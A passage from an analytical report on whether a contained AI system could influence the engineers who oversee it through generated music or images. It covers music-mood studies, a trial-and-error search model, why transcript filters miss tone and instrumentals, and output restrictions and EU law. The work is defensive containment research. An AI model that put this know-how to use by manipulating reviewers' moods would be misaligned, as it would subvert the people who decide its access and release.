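| Top-ranked songs, with EEG updates | 10.5 | 69.5 |
| Top-ranked songs, no updates | 9.5 | 60.1 |
| Bottom-ranked songs, no updates | 6.3 | 51.1 |
| Bottom-ranked songs, with EEG updates | 4.9 | 49.2 |

With EEG updates, the top-ranked songs produced significantly more chills than the bottom-ranked ones, and the gap in pleasure was about 20 points, roughly one standard deviation. But the effect of the feedback itself is the difference between the first two rows, which was one chill and 9.4 points of pleasure (95% interval −3.6 to 22.5). Neither difference was statistically significant, so the EEG updates may have helped a good deal or not at all.

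The updated playlist did clearly beat the other top-ranked one on the system's EEG-based pleasure score. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the system was choosing songs to raise that same score. The score may partly reflect familiarity, since Kondoh and colleagues trained the EEG model to tell people's old favourites from a stranger's choices. They also tested the model on short stretches of EEG that overlapped with the training data, so its accuracy of 74% is probably too high. They declare that they are employees of VIE, the company that makes the earphones.

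The songs participants had found over years of ordinary listening affected them far more than any playlist the system picked from 7,225 songs. Participants averaged 20.7 chills with the songs they brought and 6.7 with another participant's songs. Their own songs had an advantage, however, because participants already knew them and the researchers played the parts most likely to cause chills.

### Other experiments with feedback

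Jin reviewed 21 studies of music that a computer had personalised or generated. Only three used a trained generator, and only one of those composed live from brain signals. That study, with 20 participants, ran the same generator with and without guidance from the listener's EEG, and the guided music produced the intended emotions more effectively.

Another experiment isolated the effect of feedback more carefully. People heard classical music with white noise over it, and the noise became quieter as their alpha waves, a brain rhythm often linked to relaxation, grew stronger. The comparison condition used the same kind of music and noise, but the noise did not follow the listener's own brain activity. Alpha waves were stronger with real feedback.

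A third experiment used no live feedback. Researchers converted each person's resting EEG into music beforehand, then tried to make the person anxious. This music reduced the anxiety, but silence and music the participants chose themselves had no significant effect. If the result replicates, one recording of a person's brain activity might be enough to produce music that reduces their anxiety.

Eight of the 21 studies had a comparison that could separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of hearing music, and all eight favoured the algorithm. But Jin rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for every type of outcome. The median study had 22 participants, and nobody has independently replicated any of the specific findings. No study measured participants' expectations, although people told that a machine is composing music from their brain activity have an obvious reason to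 expect something special.

Participants in this research also tend to cooperate. In *Music-to My Brain*, listeners tried to raise an EEG marker of activity in the ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward system, and their favourite music became more rewarding as they succeeded. Much of the result in such an experiment comes from the listener's own effort. A system secretly trying to change an engineer's mood would not have that help, and it would not normally have EEG readings from her.

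### The best of a hundred tracks

A simple calculation shows how much a system could gain by trial and error. Suppose the true effects of 100 tracks on one listener's mood follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the effect-size scale. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so playing the best track instead of a random one would improve her mood by about 2.5 × 0.2, or 0.5, on that scale.

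The system cannot observe true effects, only measurements that include chance variation, such as a bad night's sleep. The track with the highest measurement is probably a good one, but it has probably been lucky as well. The expected gain is

gain = *r* × *m* × *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the true effects, *m* is how many standard deviations the best track lies above the mean, and *r* is the correlation between measured and true effects. If *r* is 0.5, the expected gain falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

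| Tracks tried | Best track, in standard deviations above the mean | Gain with perfect measurement | Gain if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0.97 | 0.49 |

Trying more tracks soon brings little extra benefit. Going from 100 tracks to a million slightly less than doubles the gain, while raising the measurement's correlation with the true effect from 0.5 to 1 doubles it.

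The same arithmetic shows how testing such a system can overstate a track's effect. With *r* at 0.5, the measured effects have a standard deviation of 0.4, so the track that scores best out of 100 would seem to be 1.0 better than average, four times its expected true gain. Testers need to play that track again and rely only on the new measurement.

Even a correlation of 0.5 takes time to reach. Suppose day-to-day changes account for half the variation in mood, as in the earlier example of a system that knows its listener. One mood rating per track gives a correlation of only about 0.27 and a gain of 0.14. Reaching 0.5 would take about four plays of each track, or 20 hours of three-minute songs. A system could save time by dropping poor tracks early, or by learning which features the good ones share.

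The starting value of 0.2 is an assumption. If tracks differed twice as much in their true effects, the same correlation would give twice the gain.

### Without the listener's reactions

If a system receives no information about how a listener reacts, it gains nothing from trial and error on her, however many tracks it can compose. If it also has no other source of information, *r* is zero and its choices are no better than random.

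The system may still have a general model of listeners. Its training data could include reviews, ratings and research on music and emotion, from which it could have learned that a fast tempo raises arousal in most people. Suppose half the variance in tracks' effects is common to all listeners and the rest depends on the individual. The predictions of a perfect model of the average listener would then have a correlation of about 0.71 with the effects on any one person, and using them to pick the best of 100 tracks would give a gain of about 0.35. That is more than the gain from feedback in the main example, and it requires no listening time.

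Any real model has errors, and a system without feedback cannot discover them. The problem grows with the number of candidates, because a search through a million pieces will tend to find the ones whose effects the model overestimates most, much as searches for unusual pictures found quirks of image networks. The table's figure of 0.49 for a million tracks assumes that the model is equally reliable at the extremes, which is doubtful.

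Feedback is also hard to remove completely. An operator who asks for "another one like the last" gives the system feedback, and so does one who keeps five tracks out of 50 if the system can later see which ones he kept. Each reaction carries little information, but the total grows over months unless the operators stop the system from retaining information between runs, as Babcock and colleagues recommended.

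### How much stronger could the effects become?

The best evidence that optimised stimuli can have stronger effects than anything people normally encounter comes from vision research. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a neural network to design images for macaques. Many of these images drove sites in the visual cortex more strongly than any natural photograph they tested. In the later experiment on the inferior temporal cortex, altered photographs also pushed one site far above its normal range. These cells can evidently respond more strongly than they do to natural images, and optimised music may likewise be able to produce stronger feelings than existing songs do.

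However, the activity of a few cells is a much simpler target than mood, which also depends on sleep, work and other people. The vision researchers had electrodes inside the brain, so their measurements were far better than an operator's ratings. They could also show thousands of photographs in a day, while playing 10,000 three-minute songs would take 500 hours. A system that produced pictures could run trials faster than one that produced music, but researchers who fitted ambiguous digits to individual viewers achieved only modest gains.

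People may also get used to optimised music. Jin points out that a generator can keep producing new pieces, which avoids the boredom of hearing one recording too often. But according to some theories, musical pleasure depends on surprise, so music that always fits the listener's state could become less rewarding. In the chills experiment, the pleasure score from the EEG fell during each playlist, though Kondoh and colleagues suggest that tiredness or changes in earphone fit may have caused this.

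Differences in taste limit what one piece can do to a large audience. The songs that gave participants their 20.7 chills had no special effect on the people they swapped songs with. But a system that can learn about one listener can exploit these differences, because a piece well fitted to her can affect her much more than one that suits everybody.

Listeners can also stop the music. This makes unpleasant sounds difficult to use and limits how many tracks a system can try, because a person who dislikes the first ten may not listen to the eleventh. Being able to stop offers little protection against music that people enjoy, and if the system can detect when they stop, it can use that as feedback.

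Musicians have searched in a similar way for centuries, repeating what audiences paid for and dropping what failed, and streaming services now match songs to individual listeners based on their listening histories. Existing music is therefore already the product of a very large search, and the best-of-100 example shows that a larger search adds little. To do much better, a system would need more accurate measurements, or kinds of music whose effects vary more than those of existing songs.

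This is a good reason to doubt that a much more enjoyable song remains to be found. It is less convincing for other effects, because audiences have spent centuries paying for music they liked, and nobody has spent that time selecting music that makes a reviewer less careful. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri found that even music's emotional effect does not always match how much listeners like it. For mood, the average effect of 1.32 for mood induction by all methods is a rough guide to how much improvement is possible. Music's usual effects are well below that, so feedback could plausibly increase them by a few tenths. An effect several times larger than 1.32 would be unlike anything in the research on music.

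## What text filters catch and what other checks can catch

To check a song, a text filter needs a transcript made by speech recognition software. The transcript contains the words but leaves out tempo, key, loudness, tone of voice and the instrumental parts. Most of the experiments on mood, and several on behaviour, changed those features. Operators therefore need to check the sound or picture itself, or restrict what the system may produce.

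### How one developer filtered speech in 2024

The clearest published account of transcript-based filtering is in OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, an older model that could listen and speak. Software transcribed what the user and the model said, and OpenAI's text classifier checked the transcripts. If the classifier found certain severe kinds of content, it blocked the output.

OpenAI tested the model's safety in much the same way. It converted written test prompts into speech and scored transcripts of the spoken replies. It scored 93% of spoken replies as safe, compared with 95% of written ones. The test could not detect a menacing tone in a reply whose words were harmless. OpenAI acknowledged that generated audio can have properties that text does not capture, such as background noise and sound effects. It also thought that erotic or violent speech might be more evocative than the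 same words in writing, so it decided to restrict such speech. But the check specific to such speech searched a transcript of the user's request for erotic or violent language.

Two other filters checked the sound. One compared the model's voice with a short list of approved voices while the model was talking, and stopped the output if the voice matched none of them. In internal tests it caught every meaningful deviation, and only 4% or 5% of its alarms were false. The other filter detected and blocked music. OpenAI built it to prevent copyright infringement, and told an early version of the voice product not to sing at all for the same reason.

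The music filter would also have stopped a manipulative instrumental, because it only had to detect music, not predict its effect on listeners. An operator who wants the music cannot use such a filter.

### What developers disclose now

Newer voice models have more safeguards, but their documentation gives less detail about how the safeguards work. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes automated checks on what the user and the model say during a conversation. The system can then steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. The card does not specify whether the checks use the audio or a transcript.

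The same card reports scores for emotional reliance, which is about as close as a developer's document comes to measuring influence on listeners. On difficult prompts from real users, the score fell from 0.88 for the previous model to 0.82 for the new one, but the difference was not statistically significant. On artificial prompts, it rose from 0.72 to 0.91. These scores grade the model's replies, and nobody measured whether users became more dependent. Testers also looked for scams and manipulation, but the card gives no separate result for either.

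Video needs checks on both pictures and sound. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* lists safety models that examine frames from the finished video, transcripts of its audio and written descriptions of its scenes. The descriptions let a text filter check video in which nobody speaks, but the filter can only catch what they mention. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) lists two safeguards for audio, scans of speech transcripts and a block on music that imitates living artists or existing works. OpenAI conceded there that perfect protection for audio is difficult. It withdrew the Sora product in April 2026.

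For music generators, the published safeguards mostly concern copyright and forbidden subjects. Google DeepMind's model card for Lyria 3, which also covers later versions, lists safety filtering, specialist testing for weaknesses, and reviews before release. The evaluations it describes covered musical quality, vocals, audio fidelity and how well the music followed the prompt, but the card contains no measure of the music's emotional influence on listeners. *A new way to express yourself* (Yawili and Hamed Torres, 2026) says that filters also compare Lyria 3's outputs with existing content. Google's developer guide, *Generate music with Lyria 3.5*, says that safety filters check every prompt and block requests for particular artists' voices or copyrighted lyrics.

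Suno is similar. When its chief executive announced a new generation of models in *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026), he mentioned screening uploaded recordings and lyrics for unauthorised use but said nothing about effects on listeners.

Google and Suno both advertise emotional effect as a feature. Google (2026) promoted Lyria 3.5 for its "emotionally nuanced vocals", and Suno offers to turn the feeling behind a reference into a new song. Both companies may run unpublished internal tests. But an ordinary music service would have little reason to treat moving its listeners as a hazard, so operators of a contained system should not expect a commercial generator's filters to screen for emotional effect.

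### Whose transcript to trust

A filter can get a song's lyrics from the system that composed it or from separate software that transcribes the audio. Lyria returns its lyrics as text with the audio, but that text records the intended words, which may differ from the words sung.

*HeartMuLa* (2026), which introduced a music generator and a lyric transcriber, measured how closely AI songs followed the lyrics in their prompts. It calculated the share of speech sounds that differed between the requested lyrics and an automatic transcript of the song. For Suno's version 5, the figure was 13% in English, 23% in Chinese and 38% in Korean. Some of those differences are the transcriber's mistakes, so the figures are a rough upper limit on how far the songs departed from their lyrics. HeartMuLa's own generator scored lower, at 9% in English, but its developers had trained it partly on examples chosen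 for a low score on this kind of measure.

A voice model's speech can also differ from its logged transcript. In a *Bug Report* on OpenAI's community forum, a user of gpt-realtime-2 said that two or three times in about two weeks of testing, the model spoke nonsense that was missing from the transcript. This is one user's account of what looks like an ordinary fault, but it is still a good reason for operators to make their own transcript from the audio people will hear and compare it with any text the system supplies. A large mismatch would justify holding the recording back.

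### Errors in transcribing songs

Singers stretch vowels, shift stresses and compete with instruments, so songs are harder to transcribe than speech. Researchers usually report the word error rate. *Exploiting Music Source Separation for Automatic Lyrics Transcription with Whisper* (2025) defines it as

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / (*S* + *D* + *H*)

where *S* is the number of words the software replaced with others, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added and *H* the number it got right. The bottom line is the number of words in the true lyrics. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

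Results depend heavily on the recordings. *VocalParse* (2026) used three collections of singing to test a system that transcribes lyrics and melody together. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) compared several speech recognisers on singing without accompaniment. The HeartMuLa project used software to separate the voice from the instruments, then tested complete songs and short clips. *Automatic Lyric Transcription for Greek Songs* (2026) includes a test on recordings with the instruments left in.

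| Software | What it transcribed | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| *VocalParse* | Three collections of singing | 3.8% to 8.2% |
| Qwen3-ASR | Two collections of unaccompanied singing | 6.0% and 6.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | The same two collections | 13.6% and 11.7% |
| HeartTranscriptor | English clips under 30 seconds | 18.7% |
| HeartTranscriptor | Complete English songs | 28.2% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Complete English songs | 39.8% |
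| A version of Whisper adapted to Greek | Greek songs with instruments | 33.4% |

At an error rate of 28.2%, a 300-word song would produce about 85 errors. The rest of the transcript is enough for a filter to work out what most songs are about, and a chorus gives the software several attempts at the same line. A filter that searches for an exact phrase does much worse. If errors were independent, a four-word phrase would be transcribed correctly only about 27% of the time. A language model that judges the general meaning of the lyrics is therefore a better filter for songs than a list of banned phrases.

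Some errors change the meaning. The Greek study sorted 200 of its best model's errors by type. In about a quarter, the model chose a similar-sounding word with a different meaning, such as "money" for "pity". Another 12% involved short grammatical words, including two Greek words for "not", which the model tended to drop in fast singing or insert where they did not belong. A transcript that is missing a "not" can still read as correct Greek.

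Software also adds words that nobody sang. *BASS* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand music, found that the models did this most in introductions and endings, which often have no lyrics. Sometimes they repeated phrases from elsewhere in the song. A filter could then raise false alarms over passages with no words.

*CAST* (2026) describes a working captioning system for television. Its developers found that Whisper left out sung words, so they had a second AI model pick out passages with lyrics and transcribe those separately. Instrumental music and wordless humming do not go to the lyrics transcriber, which is sensible for captions. Better transcription will therefore give a text filter more of the lyrics to check, but none of the instrumental music or humming.

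### Predicting the mood of a piece

Software can estimate the emotion in a recording from the sound. Researchers have people rate many clips for valence and arousal, train a model on some of the ratings and test how well it predicts the others. They often score it with *R*², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain. A perfect model scores 1, one that always predicts the average rating scores 0, and one that does worse than that has a negative score.

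Dai, Tan and Yang (2026), in *Predicting Music Valence and Arousal via Textual and Multimodal In-Context Learning*, tested predictions for 60 half-minute clips of Western pop, each rated by 40 people. Their best method used the language model GPT-5, which could not process the audio. GPT-5 received the lyrics, another program's written description of the sound, a first estimate from a small audio model, and 80 worked examples from Chinese pop songs. *Memo2496* (2025) trained and tested its models within one large collection of music.

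| Method | *R*² for valence | *R*² for arousal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without examples | −0.80 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 with 80 examples and all three kinds of information | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 with 80 examples, description of the sound only | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 with 80 examples, lyrics only | −0.27 | 0.09 |
| Best model in *Memo2496* | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The lyrics-only row is the most relevant to text filters. From lyrics alone, GPT-5 predicted valence less accurately than if it had given every song the average score, and it could infer almost nothing about arousal. The lyrics were automatic transcripts, so transcription errors may explain some of the failure. A written description of the sound helped much more than the lyrics did. An operator could therefore make a text filter somewhat more useful by giving it a description of each track as well as the lyrics.

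Arousal is easier to predict than valence, perhaps because it follows physical features such as tempo and loudness more closely. Predictions also become much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of music. One of the audio models that Dai and colleagues trained explained more than half the variation in ratings for music from its training collection, but for Chinese pop it explained only 10% of the variation in arousal and none in valence. *Sectional Structure and Emotional Dynamics in Chinese Pop Songs* (2026) used models whose predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.80 for valence and 0.86 for arousal, but this was also on music from their training collection. Music by a new AI system could differ from any existing collection, so operators would have to collect new ratings to know whether the predictions were still accurate.

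Dai and colleagues predicted the average emotion that people hear in a clip, which may differ from what an individual feels. Even a perfect prediction of what a listener will feel would not show why the system composed the piece. Suppose a system composes 10,000 tracks. It designed ten of them to relax reviewers before a decision, and a quarter of the others happen to be relaxing too. A perfect detector of relaxing music would flag about 2,500 tracks, and only ten of those would be manipulative. The ten may sound just like the others. They are manipulative because of the system's aim and the decision they influence, and neither is in the recording.

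Operators could instead measure the influence directly. They could give reviewers practice requests, play the system's music to a random half and ordinary music to the other half, and compare how often each group approves. If the system's music raised approvals as much as the cheerful songs did in Ziv's first experiment, from 40% to about 66%, 56 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 requests in each group. That is a lot of work for one song but might be reasonable for a generator that thousands of people will use.

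### Flashing images

Broadcasters already use an automatic filter for one harmful effect of images, and it doesn't analyze text. Roughly one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy, in which flashing light or certain patterns can make large groups of cells in the visual cortex fire together and set off a seizure. British television had guidelines on flashing by the mid-1990s, after a 1993 noodle commercial caused seizures. On 16 December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* in Japan showed an explosion as several seconds of rapidly alternating red and blue. Nearly 700 people, most of them children, went to hospital. Japanese broadcasters adopted guidelines the following year, and the British regulator tightened its own, with particular attention to red.

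The British rules define a flash as a pair of opposing changes in brightness of at least 20 candelas per square metre, when the darker image is below 160. A sequence fails if it has more than three flashes a second and the flashing covers more than a quarter of the screen. The rules count changes to or from a saturated red separately, and they also limit bold stripes. Programs such as the Harding test measure these quantities frame by frame and show the editor which frames to change.

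This works because researchers know which physical features cause the harm and roughly at what levels they become dangerous. The program does not need information about who made the video or why. The limits lower the risk but don't remove it, because people vary in sensitivity and sit at different distances from the screen.

No such threshold exists for mood. Slow music in a minor key has no tempo at which it becomes dangerous, and the same piece can affect two listeners in opposite ways. The nearest equivalent for sound is a limit on loudness and sudden increases in it, which would soften the startle reflex. A loudness limit and a flash test would both be easy to add to a contained system, but they would have little effect on whether an engineer approves a request.

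### Restricting what the system may produce

Since checks on finished music and pictures miss so much, operators may prefer to limit the output in advance. Babcock and colleagues class containment measures by how much they burden the developer. Light measures take about as much effort as adopting a software library, medium ones noticeably reduce performance or convenience, and heavy ones severely limit the system's usefulness. Babcock and colleagues also recommend that containment software keep track of any channel it does not fully restrict, which would include music and images, and help its users treat that channel with caution.

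One option is to accept only a written score, which fixed software then plays with a standard set of instruments. A score of 1,000 notes, at about 15 bits each for pitch, length and loudness, holds some 15,000 bits, about 17,000 times less than a three-minute CD recording. Accepting only scores removes singing, tone of voice and nearly all the space for hidden data in the sound. It also loses everything else that depends on a particular performance or recording. Melody, tempo and key remain, and they can affect mood by themselves. The 15,000 bits are also still far more than the few tens that Lampson was willing to let a bill leak. For pictures, the equivalent would be a diagram that fixed software draws from a list of simple shapes, which would rule out anything like a photograph.

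Shorter outputs carry proportionally less information and give a mood less time to develop. Google's Lyria 3 Clip model produces only 30-second pieces, for convenience rather than safety. A 30-second limit might not be enough, because people who heard half a minute of sad piano music while reading a story later said they would be more willing to help the person in it. The limit would also rule out most complete songs.

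Removing listener feedback prevents a system from learning what works on a particular person, though it can still use general knowledge about listeners. Lyria 3.5 happens to have a similar limit. According to Google's guide, each piece is a single request and can't be refined over several turns. Suno's latest models let users revise one section or even one word of a song, which is much more useful to a musician but also gives the system much more information about what the user likes. Without feedback, operators must either do without revisions or start again with a system that has no record of the earlier attempts.

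Another approach is to let only reviewers who cannot grant the system access, extend its tests or release it hear the music, so that a change in their mood cannot directly lead to any of those decisions. The decision-makers would receive a written report and never hear the music. This keeps the music at full quality and mainly requires staff time, though some judgement is lost because the decision-makers rely on other people's descriptions. Enthusiastic reviewers could still influence their colleagues. The approach protects the laboratory but not the public, because the operators can no longer choose the audience once they publish the music.

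The most complete restriction is to allow no music, pictures or other aesthetic output. This would barely reduce the usefulness of a system that writes code or checks proofs, so it should be the default there, but it would make a music generator useless. Even under this restriction, a system that produces text can still use the medium in which AI has been most persuasive in experiments.

### The European rule on subliminal and manipulative techniques

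Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits selling, putting into service or using an AI system that deploys subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

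The Act's introductory text mentions audio, image and video stimuli that people cannot perceive. In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the prohibition, which are not binding but show how the Commission interprets the law. Their examples of subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly to notice and speech that is very quiet or masked by other sounds. Their examples of manipulative techniques include background audio or images that alter people's moods, for instance by making them more anxious, enough to change their behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. Wordless music can therefore fall under the rule even when everyone can hear it. This coverage is useful because the experiments on hidden speech found little sign that it influences what people do.

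The harm threshold excludes most effects researchers have measured. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A shopper who buys French wine instead of German has not suffered significant harm, and under the Act, ordinary lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself. If a song led an engineer to give a system more access, the case would depend on what the system then did, or was likely to do. A prosecutor would not have to prove that the provider intended harm, but would have to show that the music changed the engineer's decision, which is difficult with one engineer and one song.

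The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Act's penalties for breaking it have applied since 2 August 2025. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay the Act's requirements for high-risk systems did not postpone the prohibition, so it remains in force in late 2026.

The EU AI Act does not cover research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. A developer that uses a system for its own purposes in the EU has put it into service, so the prohibition in Article 5 applies. Before that point, an engineer who listens to a contained system's music in a laboratory test probably has no protection under Article 5 and depends on whatever restrictions her employer has chosen.
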